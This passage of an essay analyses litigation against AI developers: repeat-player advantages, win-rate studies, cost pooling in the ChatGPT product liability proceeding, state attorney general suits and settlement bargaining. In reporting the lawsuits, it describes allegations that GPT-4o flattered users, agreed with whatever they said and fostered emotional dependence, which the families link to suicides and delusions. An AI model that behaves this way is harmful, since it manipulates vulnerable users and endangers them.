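Some of the company's advantages predate the dispute. A repeat player knows what went wrong in earlier cases, so it can change its practices to avoid the same trouble and build a record that will help it next time. Galanter's example is the company that writes the form contract, and a frontier developer likewise writes the terms its users accept. It also chooses which safety tests to run, which results to write down and how long to keep conversation logs. Bereaved parents can't prepare in this way, and may not know that their child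 was confiding in a chatbot until after the death.

Experience also makes each case cheaper. Suppose a developer's first chatbot death case requires $3 million of preparation, including legal research, experts and a search of the company's files, and every case costs another $500,000 to defend. A developer with ten cases pays $800,000 per case, while one with a single case pays $3.5 million. The family's lawyer has to do similar groundwork and, with only one such client, can't spread the cost across several cases.

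Repeat players can also develop good informal relations with the people who run the courts. Galanter quotes research on a court clerk who scheduled debt cases so that the heaviest users could get through theirs together. The clerk came to know the creditors' representatives well and tended to be more receptive to their side. This is probably the advantage that matters least to a frontier developer, because the suits against OpenAI are in several courts and judges rather than clerks make the important decisions. It could matter more in a coordinated proceeding, where the same lawyers appear before one judge for years, but the claimants' lead lawyers get to know the judge too.

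A company that expects more claims has a bargaining reputation to protect. If OpenAI tells the Raines that it will go to trial rather than pay more than a certain sum, they have some reason to believe it, because giving in would encourage the next family to hold out for more. The Raines can make the same threat, but they have no future cases that would suffer if they backed down.

Galanter noted that one-shotters sometimes have an offsetting advantage. A one-shotter doesn't have to worry about reprisals in later dealings, so he can fight as hard as he likes, and he may convince the other side that he is angry enough to keep fighting whatever he stands to lose. Parents who care more about a public trial than about money could make that threat believable, but less so if their lawyer has advanced $300,000 in expenses and needs a recovery to get the money back.

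Repeat players can also risk losing some cases to get a better result overall. Suppose a family has an even chance of winning $10 million or nothing. The claim is worth $5 million on average, but the family has only one try. Galanter expects a party in this position to concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome, even if that means accepting less than the average. A developer facing 100 such claims can focus on the total, which it expects to be $500 million. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) is $50 million, or 10% of the expected total, compared with 100% for the family.

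Suits over AI may not be independent, however, because people who blame the same model will rely on many of the same internal documents and legal arguments. A developer that loses one case is therefore more likely to lose the others. If the correlation between any two of the 100 cases is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about $355 million, or 71% of the expected bill. Any single verdict matters much less to an insurance company defending claims from unrelated car accidents, the kind of company Galanter had in mind.

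The remaining advantages concern the rules. A repeat player can lobby for better rules and choose which cases to fight based on the precedents they might set. The Raines gain no money from a ruling that helps families who sue in 2030, but OpenAI might save a great deal from one that helps defendants. Experienced parties are also better at telling which rules will make a practical difference. For example, a developer might accept a statute that lets users sue over unsafe chatbots if it caps damages so low that no law firm would take the case.

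Companies don't always use these advantages well. Galanter cites research on insurers whose employees took large cases to trial when settling would have been better for the company, because approving a large settlement could have hurt their own careers. A developer's legal department could easily have the same problem.

These advantages can exist even when the judge is unbiased. In Galanter's account, a court can apply the same rules to everyone and still tend to favor the side that can plan, because that side is usually also richer.

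### Win rates in trial courts

In *Afterword* (1975), Galanter compared his argument with data that Craig Wanner had collected from civil trial courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Businesses and government bodies brought 58% of the cases but were defendants in only 33%. When they sued individuals, they won a complete victory 65% of the time. Individuals who sued businesses or government bodies won a complete victory only 20% of the time. Of every 100 cases filed, 26 ended in complete victory for an organization over an individual, and fewer than three in complete victory for an individual over an organization.

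This very large gap doesn't tell us much about injury suits. Many of the organizations' cases were easy ones, such as debt collections. Injury claims often end in settlement, and Wanner's five-point scale put a formal settlement one step below complete victory, so a family that settled for millions would not appear in the 20%. The gap in average scores was less lopsided but still clear, at 4.4 for organizations suing individuals and 3.1 for individuals suing organizations. Galanter pointed out that the mix of cases could not fully explain the difference, because organizations did better in almost every common type of case, and as defendants too.

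Frontier developers have more in common with the big businesses in *Corporations in Court* (Dunworth and Rogers 1996), a study of their litigation in federal courts from 1971 to 1991. It found that the largest companies won more often than other litigants, both as plaintiffs and as defendants. But the largest companies may have had stronger cases as well as more experience, and the two effects can't be separated using win rates alone.

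### Win rates on appeal

Most later researchers have studied appeals, partly because appellate opinions are public and easy to collect. For *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987), Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues sampled opinions from 16 state supreme courts at five-year intervals between 1870 and 1970. Law students read all 5,904 opinions and recorded who the parties were and who won. Opinions rarely mention how rich a party is, so the researchers ranked parties by type. They assumed, for example, that a corporation is usually stronger than an individual and a city or state government usually stronger than a corporation.

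Appellate courts uphold most rulings, so a simple win rate flatters whichever side appeals less often. To avoid this, Wheeler and colleagues calculated a "net advantage":

net advantage of A over B = (share of A's appeals against B that A wins) − (share of B's appeals against A that B wins)

Corporations won 39.1% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals won 37.3% of theirs against corporations, so the corporations' net advantage was 1.8 percentage points. If it made no difference who the parties were, the net advantage would be about zero.

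Across all pairings of stronger and weaker parties, the stronger side won 42.0% of its appeals and the weaker side 36.8%, a net advantage of 5.2 points. City and state governments had an advantage of 8.4 points over individuals. In tort cases, businesses of all sizes had an advantage of 4.3 points over individuals. This is the most relevant figure here, but it rests on only 548 appeals. By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about −4 to +13 points.

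The advantage in disputes between private parties also shrank over time, from 6.3 points in 1870–1900 to 1.8 in 1940–1970. Among the most unequal pairs, it fell from 18 points to 3, although the earlier figure comes from only about 100 cases.

In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), Songer, Sheehan and Haire applied the same measure to a random sample of published federal appeals court decisions from 1925 to 1988 and found larger differences. Businesses had an advantage of 6.3 points over individuals, and the federal government had one of 34.5 points. About half of the disputes between businesses and individuals were tort cases. The businesses' advantage varied widely between periods. It reached 33.6 points in 1937–1945, but in 1961–1969 individuals had an advantage of 6.4 points.

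Songer and colleagues also report that Songer and Sheehan had earlier found a much larger business advantage in a study of three federal appeals courts in a single year, and that Atkins had found one in England.

| Court and period | Researchers | Businesses' net advantage over individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 16 state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Wheeler and colleagues | 1.8 points for corporations; 4.3 for all businesses in tort cases |
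| Federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 | Songer and colleagues | 6.3 points |
| Three federal appeals courts, 1986 | Songer and Sheehan | Nearly 20 points |
| English Court of Appeal | Atkins | 14 points |

The pattern does not hold in some of the highest courts. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan and colleagues, 1992) compared ten types of litigant in the US Supreme Court and found that those with more resources did not consistently do better. Poor individuals even had an advantage over state governments. Success depended heavily on whether the justices were liberal or conservative at the time. In the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals tended to do better than both businesses and government.

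Businesses usually have an advantage over individuals on appeal, but its size varies widely between courts and periods. The two broadest American studies found an advantage of two to six points, which is much smaller than most people would guess from the difference in resources.

### Whether experience is the cause

Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had yet shown that repeat play itself matters. Organizations that often litigate also tend to be rich and powerful, so a proper test would compare parties that are equally powerful but differ in how often they go to court. Lempert knew of only one recent study that came close. That study, of how Russian businesses handled disputes, found no consistent effect of repeat play and is probably weak evidence about American courts.

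Experience can even be a handicap in criminal court. A defendant with previous convictions has been through the process before, but he tends to do worse at trial and receives a harsher sentence. Lempert suspects that repeat play matters less than money and power, and that it helps mainly when a party also has them.

Most researchers have also measured experience crudely, treating every business as a repeat player and every individual as a one-shotter. Songer and colleagues checked this assumption by searching for earlier appearances by the businesses in 50 cases from 1988. Only 24 had appeared in the federal appeals courts in the previous five years. Even a company that is often in court may have little experience with the type of case at hand. For example, a retailer that has fought a thousand slip-and-fall claims could be new to patent law.

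#### Money and lawyers

Better lawyers could also explain the stronger party's advantage. Wheeler and colleagues tested this by recording whether each side had a solo lawyer or a firm. The stronger party still had an advantage of 5.4 points when both sides had a firm and 6.2 points when both had a solo lawyer. Unequal representation therefore can't explain the whole gap, although "a firm" is a rough category that includes both two-person partnerships and large corporate practices.

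Lawyers seemed to make a difference for the weaker side. Weaker parties won 30.9% of their appeals when they had a solo lawyer and their opponent had a firm, and 43.9% when the roles were reversed. This gap is larger than the overall gap between stronger and weaker parties, but it may exaggerate the lawyers' effect, because a good firm can choose stronger cases. Against the strongest opponents, having the better type of lawyer barely helped, though there were very few such cases.

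Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016) looked at lawyers more closely in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combining outcome statistics with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that those lawyers independently contribute to their clients' success. The results held when they accounted for the judges' ideology. This is good evidence that lawyers are part of the explanation. It also fits Lempert's view, because a rich company can hire an excellent lawyer for its first case.

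#### Stronger cases

Organizations may win more often because they are more often in the right. They can drop their own weak claims, pay valid claims against them before anyone sues, and litigate only the cases they expect to win. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1996), suggested another reason individuals' suits might be weaker. Individuals differ more than corporations in how much of a burden they find suing, and those who find it a light burden will file even when their chances are poor. Their data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases were generally consistent with this explanation.

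Galanter had anticipated the objection. He replied that a strong case is partly a product of being a repeat player, because a company that plans ahead and keeps good records will have better evidence when someone sues. Subtracting the merits of the case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

A win-rate study would count any victory for the defendant the same way, but the reason for the victory matters a lot in judging whether lawsuits discipline AI developers. If OpenAI wins because it tested its model carefully and fixed what it found, the threat of liability has worked. But it could also win because its lawyers taught staff not to write down worrying results, in which case the threat has failed and perhaps made things worse.

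#### Judges

Some parties might win more often because judges are more sympathetic to them. Songer and colleagues separated the effect of party type from that of the judges' politics using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effects of several factors at once. They placed parties on a four-step scale, from individuals through businesses and state or local governments to the federal government. Each step up multiplied the odds of a successful appeal by 1.39, which would raise an individual's 26% chance to about 33%. The odds were multiplied by 1.61 when the judges' political party made them more likely to disagree with the lower court, so politics had a larger effect than one step in status.

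The estimate probably overstates the advantage of being a business, because it assumes that every step is equally large. Governments did far better than anyone else, which raises the average. In the raw figures, businesses won 30.8% of their appeals, compared with 26.1% for individuals.

Controlling for judges' politics also leaves open whether judges of both parties defer to the government. Lempert thinks they may, since judges are part of the governing establishment themselves. He adds that government lawyers have too many cases to appeal them all, so they choose the strongest, while private lawyers earn fees from appeals whether or not they win. Farole (1999), in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, studied five state supreme courts and suggested that governments might be special litigants rather than typical repeat players. That possibility is a reason not to apply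 the 34.5-point figure, or anything like it, to OpenAI, since a company doesn't get the deference that a government might.

A litigant's chances also depend on the court. In *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, Brace and Hall searched all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 for civil disputes between unequal parties. They concluded that the context in which a court works strongly influences these disputes. A family suing a developer might therefore have noticeably different prospects in two states, even with the same facts and lawyers.

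#### Missing cases

Win rates leave out the many disputes that never produce a ruling. Parties settle most cases, and they don't settle at random, so decided cases are a poor guide to the rest. Lempert points out that doctors win more than half of malpractice trials but also pay many patients before trial, and can spend enormous sums on the cases they win.

He also asks how often each side *should* win. Many New York malpractice claims had no negligent injury behind them. If those claims had gone to trial, a high win rate for doctors could have shown that the courts were accurate, rather than that doctors had an unfair advantage. Nobody has an equivalent count of valid claims against AI developers.

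Winners also don't always collect what the court awards. Lempert cites research finding that businesses suing individuals over debts in small claims court usually win but often collect only a fraction of the award. Individuals who beat a company are likely to be paid in full. With a contingency fee, suing also can't leave an injured person much worse off financially. By that measure, Lempert argues, tort plaintiffs as a group clearly gain from litigation, whatever their win rate.

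Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, takes a more favorable view of Galanter's theory. He stresses that researchers have consistently found that organizations beat individuals, across many courts and periods. He accepts that these researchers can rarely measure resources except by type of party, and adds that they don't know what each party wanted. A litigant who eventually loses may still have gained the delay or publicity it mainly wanted. Both aims are plausible in AI cases, since a developer whose revenue is growing fast would rather pay a given sum in five years than now, and a bereaved family might care more about warning other parents than about the verdict.

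Lempert is persuasive about cause. The appellate studies show that organizations do better, but not how much of the difference comes from experience. He guesses that richer parties do better in court, and doubts only that repeat play is the main reason.

### Following one company, and comparing companies in arbitration

One way around the problem is to follow one company as it gains experience. Hamzehzadeh (2010), in *Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter*, did this with Wal-Mart, using a random sample of 226 labor and employment cases from the 1960s to the 2000s. The study treats Wal-Mart as a one-shotter until the end of the 1980s and as a repeat player after that. The results support Galanter's prediction that the company would win more often in the later period.

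This removes differences between companies, but over those decades Wal-Mart grew from a small chain of shops into one of the richest companies in the world. Employment law and the judges who applied it also changed a good deal. A sample of 226 cases is too small to separate all of these influences.

Arbitration allows a better comparison, because many companies of different sizes face similar claims under the same procedure. In their 2015 article *After the Revolution*, Horton and Chandrasekher examined nearly 5,000 complaints that consumers filed with the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, between 2009 and 2013. They reported that the companies that arbitrated most often won more and paid less than companies with only one case. Since this compares companies with other companies, the difference between organizations and individuals can't be the whole explanation.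 But the companies that arbitrate most often are probably also among the largest, so wealth could explain part of the result.

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) comes closest to isolating an advantage that only experience provides. It examines disputes between investors and financial firms, in which both sides receive the same randomly generated list of possible arbitrators and can reject some of them. A firm that has been through this many times knows which arbitrators tend to favor the industry, while most investors don't. The paper estimates that investors would receive about $60,000 more on average if neither side had a say in the choice.

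About 40% of that effect comes from the arbitrators' own incentives. They earn money only when the parties choose them, so competition for work pushes arbitrators across the whole pool to lean toward the industry. A customer who carefully researched every name on the list would still have to choose from that pool.

These findings apply to a frontier developer only when an arbitration clause keeps a dispute out of court. A court assigns the judge, who earns the same salary whoever wins. Parties have some influence over which court hears a case, but much less than they have over the choice of an arbitrator. So if developers send most users' claims to arbitration, repeat play will probably matter more than the court studies suggest.

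### What carries over to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit Galanter's definition of a repeat player. They are young companies and the claims against them are new, so they haven't had decades to learn how juries react to chatbot cases or which arguments persuade appellate judges. Google has much more experience of litigation in general. But Galanter's definition also includes the expectation of future litigation, and OpenAI and Anthropic fit that part well. OpenAI is already defending many suits at once and has every reason to expect more and prepare for them as a group.

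An AI developer can also buy much of the experience it lacks. Large defense firms have spent decades on cases about drugs, cars and tobacco, and a developer can hire one before its first hearing. The dispute between Galanter and Lempert therefore makes little practical difference to the Raines, because their opponent has both money and access to experience.

The reason frequent litigants tend to win affects what might help a family suing a company over a death. If the main reason is better lawyers, the family can close much of the gap by hiring an equally good firm, and a firm that handles many such cases has experience of its own. If the main reason is what the company did before the death, such as the terms it wrote and the records it kept, even an excellent lawyer can't change that afterward.

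Galanter's condition that the repeat player has little at stake in any one case fits AI developers less well. The damages in one death case are small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product could raise the value of every similar claim. A developer may therefore have more to lose in the first few cases than a typical repeat player does. Most car insurers, for example, never face a verdict that could affect their whole business in this way.

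If the court records are a fair guide, the advantage of frequent litigants probably weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions less than the theory might suggest. In the earlier example, *e*, the share of losses that the developer ends up paying for, was 0.1, partly because half of the claims (by value) led to payment. Suppose the developer's experience and money lower that half to 45%, in line with the five-point advantage in the state supreme courts. Then *e* falls to 0.09, and the precaution that prevents $5 million in expected losses saves the developer $450,000 instead of $500,000. Even if only 20% of claims led to payment, it would save $200,000, far more than the $19,000 it would save if people claimed as rarely as the New York patients did.

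This comparison measures an advantage in appeals, not in getting claims dismissed or settled cheaply, and it leaves out families who decide not to sue because they expect to lose. Still, it suggests that a developer gains more from the claims people never bring than from a slightly better record in court.

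## How injured people pool their resources

Injured people who could not afford to sue alone can share the costs, which makes more claims worth filing. If developers save the most from claims that nobody files, these arrangements help claimants the most.

| Arrangement | Who pays the costs | Who decides | Claims it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency fee | The law firm, for a share of any recovery | The client, on the firm's advice | Small claims, and costly ones with poor odds |
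| Class action | The lawyers for the class, who recover their costs if they win | Those lawyers and a few named plaintiffs, though a judge must approve any settlement | Injuries that differ from person to person |
| Coordinated proceeding | Each claimant's firm, including its part of the joint costs | Lead lawyers on shared work, each client on settlement | Unusual cases, and claims too small to file alone |
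| Outside funding | An investor, for a share of any recovery | The client, though the investor chooses which cases to back | Cases with a modest likely payout |
| Non-profit law group | Donors | The client, once the group has chosen the case | Cases outside the group's mission or capacity |

### Lawyers who bring similar cases many times

The Raines have only one case against OpenAI, but their law firm has many. Edelson PC (2026) lists suits against OpenAI over a murder in Connecticut, a stalking case and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and one against Google over a suicide involving its Gemini chatbot. The firm also helped win a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from Anthropic. It employs technologists to test AI systems and works on contingency. The list comes from an advertisement, but it shows how a one-shotter can hire much of the experience that Galanter attributed to repeat players.

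Two other groups gained experience by suing Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. The Social Media Victims Law Center is a law firm founded in 2021, and Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) is a non-profit. In a November 2025 petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they say they began investigating chatbot injuries in July 2024 and filed their first case over a death that October. By the time of the petition, they had six cases against Character.AI and had retained several AI experts. Tech Justice Law then helped Edelson prepare the Raines' complaint, which drew heavily on the Character.AI work. Ramakrishnan's worry that claimants will struggle to find experts therefore applies less to these groups than to a lawyer with a single AI case.

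A non-profit can choose a case for its importance rather than its likely fee, but its budget is limited. Tech Justice Law usually works with private firms. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI in October, one with the Social Media Victims Law Center and two with McKool Smith, a large trial firm. The private firms probably carry most of the financial risk.

Outside funding moves some of that risk to an investor. Suppose an investor pays the $300,000 of expenses in the Florida pastor's case and is owed $900,000 if the pastor wins. After his lawyer's one-third fee, the pastor would keep $1.1 million of a $3 million settlement, instead of $1.7 million without funding. He would keep only $100,000 of a $1.5 million settlement, instead of $700,000. Funding can therefore make a claimant less willing to accept a low offer. It also makes modest claims unattractive, because the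 investor would take most of the money.

### Small losses and class actions

None of this helps a user who loses $200 by following a chatbot's advice. But if a million users lose $200 each, their losses total $200 million, and a class action lets a few of them sue for everyone. The other members usually don't have to do anything, and in most suits for money they can opt out. Before the suit can go ahead as a class action, a judge must find that the questions the members have in common outweigh the individual ones.

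Claims about a company-wide policy fit this test best. Two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about privacy, because outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes another, filed that October for a mother and her two children, over the collection of children's data.

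Injury claims rarely suit class actions because the facts differ from person to person. Whether ChatGPT contributed to a suicide, for example, depends on what the person typed, their health and what else was happening at the time. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and illnesses varied so much. Lawyers have since handled most mass injury litigation as separate suits.

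An arbitration clause can also require each user to proceed alone, although courts don't always enforce one. ChatGPT users proposed a class action accusing Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge refused to send them to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Courts can also stop claimants from suing several developers together. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a federal judge told a group of writers to bring separate copyright suits against Anthropic, Google and four other companies.

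AI tools might help with claims that no lawyer will take. A chatbot can draft a simple complaint for almost nothing, and many of the opinions Yu and Hutson counted show that people already use AI in court. But those opinions don't show that suing has become cheaper, and invented citations presumably waste everyone's time.

AI may help people with serious injuries more by making lawyers cheaper than by replacing them. In the earlier example, a lawyer with a 60% chance of winning would break even only if a win brought in $2.6 million. If AI halved the lawyer's time, $1.6 million would be enough. But AI would not halve a medical expert's fees, and OpenAI's lawyers can use the same tools.

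### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

A coordinated proceeding works well for injuries that are too different for a class action but raise many of the same questions. Each claimant keeps their own lawsuit and lawyer, while one judge manages the shared work. The main AI example is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in California.

The Raines filed first, on August 26, 2025. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits, with the Lanier Law Firm joining them in one. Fortune (2025) reported that six of these suits concerned adults and one a teenager, and that four of the seven people had died by suicide. Eight days after filing, the lawyers petitioned to bring all eight cases together.

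The eight cases all involve the model GPT-4o. The claimants argue that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent, with human-like mannerisms, a lasting memory of personal details and a tendency to agree with whatever users said. In the petition, the lawyers estimated they would need sworn testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If each family questioned the same 20 employees separately, there would be 160 sessions instead of 20.

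Savings like these can change which cases are worth bringing. In the same example, suppose $250,000 of the lawyer's $400,000 in time and $200,000 of the $300,000 in expenses go to shared questions, such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. If 33 cases split those costs equally, the lawyer breaks even on a win of $1 million instead of $2.6 million. With a 30% chance of winning, the break-even win falls from $6.1 million to $2.3 million. Many people with serious but nonfatal injuries might then find a lawyer.

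Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. Four more cases had joined by then, bringing the total to 12. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* lists them as filed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, the woman killed in Connecticut. The law firm Edelson represents both the Raines and the bank.

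Murphy's order gives no reasons for their opposition, but they may have feared delay. He paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, and during the pause nobody could file motions about discovery or challenge the complaints. OpenAI no longer needed its own motion for a pause, which was scheduled for February 19. The Raines, who had sued ten weeks before the next families, lost some of that lead. Coordination therefore helps later claimants more than the first one. It can also help the defendant, since OpenAI avoids repeating the same testimony and arguments in several courts.

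By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One plaintiff, Charbel Habib, is a civil engineer in Lebanon who lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was going to suffer. The family waited three months for information from the Lebanese police before Habib found American lawyers, including the founder of Tech Justice Law. In October they filed his California lawsuit, which he would have had little chance of financing alone.

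Fifteen months after the Raines sued, a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service and therefore not subject to products liability. The families reply that OpenAI's design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. Pooling cuts the cost of each case, but it also means that if Schulman agrees with OpenAI, all the families who rely on products liability could lose those claims at once, though not their negligence claims.

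A California coordination order doesn't reach federal courts, so some closely related cases remain outside it. The estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court. Hagens Berman represents the estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case because the state proceeding would not resolve all of its claims. As a result, two firms are preparing cases about the same two deaths.

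The Tumbler Ridge cases are in federal court as well. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Edelson filed seven in April and that people who were at the school filed another 30 in September. Separate proceedings waste some effort, but a bad ruling from one judge does not automatically end the claims before the others.

### The lawyers who lead large proceedings

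In their petition, the families' lawyers argued that mass injury cases almost always settle only after a court has brought them together. Whoever leads the proceeding then has a lot of influence over the outcome. Federal courts do this through multidistrict litigation, in which a panel sends cases from around the country to one judge for pretrial work. The judge usually appoints a small group of lead lawyers for the claimants. These lawyers often come from the same few firms, and they can earn an extra "common benefit" fee taken from all the claimants' recoveries.

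Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the 'Haves' on Your Side*, defend these repeat lawyers. They note that multidistrict litigation makes up more than a third of the federal civil docket and includes some of the country's largest disputes, such as the opioid cases. Building on Galanter's theory, they argue that a lawyer who expects to bring more cases might turn down a quick settlement to get a ruling that helps future clients. They think multidistrict litigation allows this more effectively than class actions or one-on-one suits because the cases are formally separate but tightly joined in practice. They accept that there are risks but argue that the benefits may outweigh them.

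Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Margaret Williams (2017) are more worried. For *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*, they mapped which lead lawyers on both sides had worked with or against each other in more than 70 product-liability and sales-practices proceedings, and found that the same lawyers kept meeting. They then read the publicly available settlements that these lawyers had negotiated outside class actions. Every settlement had at least one term that helped the defendant end the litigation, such as a right to withdraw unless enough claimants accepted. Nearly all had a term that increased the lead lawyers' common-benefit fees.

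Lead lawyers can have a financial reason to prefer a settlement that is worse for the claimants. Suppose a developer can pay $520 million with 5% going to the lead lawyers, or $500 million with 8% going to them. The second deal saves the developer $20 million and gives the lead lawyers $40 million instead of $26 million, but the claimants and their own lawyers get $34 million less. The lead lawyers may never consciously put their own interests ahead of their clients', but the fee could still affect their judgment. They will also probably negotiate with the same defense lawyers again, which may also influence them.

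Burch and Williams have better evidence about how the lawyers behave, but it doesn't establish that claimants would do better with less experienced leaders. A newcomer might take a smaller fee but win a much smaller settlement. Deciding the argument would require rerunning the same proceeding with different lawyers, which nobody can do.

The total the developer pays matters most for discipline, whereas much of Burch and Williams's concern is how the money is divided. In the example, the developer's bill falls by only 4%, but the claimants lose nearly 7%. An experienced lawyer who raises the total could strengthen a developer's incentive to be careful even while taking too much of the money.

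Several law firms are competing for clients and influence in the ChatGPT cases, which gives plaintiffs some protection against a cozy deal between their lawyers and the defense. Edelson opposed the coordination that the Social Media Victims Law Center wanted, and Hagens Berman has its own case in federal court. This protection could weaken if one group ends up negotiating for all the plaintiffs.

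### What state attorneys general add

States can also help injured people by suing developers themselves. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The defendants in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) are five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the office also accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children and suppressing internal safety warnings.

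State attorneys general also pool their resources, though they already have lawyers and legal powers. They can demand documents before filing any suit, which a family normally can't. On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covers advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* explains that one state leads an investigation like this and all the members share what it finds.

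Under consumer-protection law, states can sue without an injured client or proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and users' arbitration clauses don't ordinarily bind the states. They can seek court orders to change a product and, in many cases, penalties for each violation. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation. If a court counted 100,000 of them, the maximum would be $1 billion, although a judge could choose a much smaller sum. A penalty works like an increase in *e* because the developer pays for some of the harm to people who never sue, though the victims might receive none of that money.

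Attorneys general can also act on a near miss that would give no private person a claim. After the Hugging Face hack, Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's lack of reasonable controls. They told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The letter couldn't force OpenAI to do anything, but six of those states sued ten weeks later.

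Eight states filed suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared lawyers and that long passages of the complaints were identical, though each state sued in its own courts. With Florida's suit, that made nine state courts considering many of the same claims. Oregon sued in November. A developer that wins in one state still has to defend itself in the others.

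The eight states' complaints share much with the families' private suits. The families' lawyers had already described ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human feeling as ways to build dependence, and the states make a similar accusation, with similar examples of suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. The private suits probably supplied some of the facts and helped make the issue prominent, but Bernard and Hendrix trace much of the approach to the states' earlier litigation against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August. The states also add new claims, including poor tax advice and the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

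Some states adopt private lawyers' ideas and also hire the lawyers. The firm representing Kentucky in a chatbot case had a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Such a firm has experience that a small state's legal staff may lack, and it can work with investigative powers and claims that no private client has. But an elected official decides whether to sue and when to settle, so families can't count on a state to pursue the harms that matter most to them.

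### A claimant with plenty of money

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is a rough test of how much money matters in such a suit, because he could pay for any lawyer or expert he wanted. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later accused it of betraying its charitable mission by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to operate for profit. He filed the federal case in August 2024. In January 2026 a judge rejected requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to end the case and set a jury trial for late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk lost in May, when the jury found that he had waited too long to sue.

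Musk could pay to take his case to a verdict, but the jury found that he had missed the filing deadline. That finding is little evidence of whether the promises he sued over were binding. His case is only loosely comparable to the families' cases, because he alleged broken promises rather than an injury. Still, he got to trial about 20 months after filing, while the Raines spent part of their first year waiting for other cases to catch up. With contingency lawyers and shared costs, the families may well be able to afford a trial too, but the legal doubts about their claims would remain.

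## How settlement sets the price and removes the ruling

Musk's case was unusual in reaching a verdict. Most injury suits that survive a motion to dismiss end in a settlement, so lawyers usually negotiate what a company pays for an injury. The settlement also ends the case before a judge or jury can decide whether the company did anything wrong.

### The bargaining range

Economists have used much the same model of settlement bargaining since the early 1970s, when William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner developed it. The claimant compares an offer with what she expects from a trial. If she puts her chance of winning at *p*, the damages are *D* and the trial would cost her side *c*₁, she should accept anything above *p*·*D* − *c*₁. The developer puts her chance at *q* and would spend *c*₂ on the trial, so it should pay up to *q*·*D* + *c*₂.

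Suppose the damages are $10 million, and the claimant puts her chance of winning at 50% while the developer puts it at 40%. A trial would cost her side $1 million and the developer $3 million. She expects a trial to leave her with $4 million, which is $5 million in damages minus her side's costs, so she will accept any settlement above that. The developer expects to lose $7 million at trial, which is $4 million in damages plus its own costs, so it will pay up to that amount. Both therefore expect to do better by settling for a sum between $4 million and $7 million than by going to trial.

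They go to trial only if no such range exists, which happens when

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *c*₁ + *c*₂

Here the left side is $1 million and the right side is $4 million, so the case should settle easily. If the claimant put her chance of winning at 90%, she would want at least $8 million and the talks would fail.

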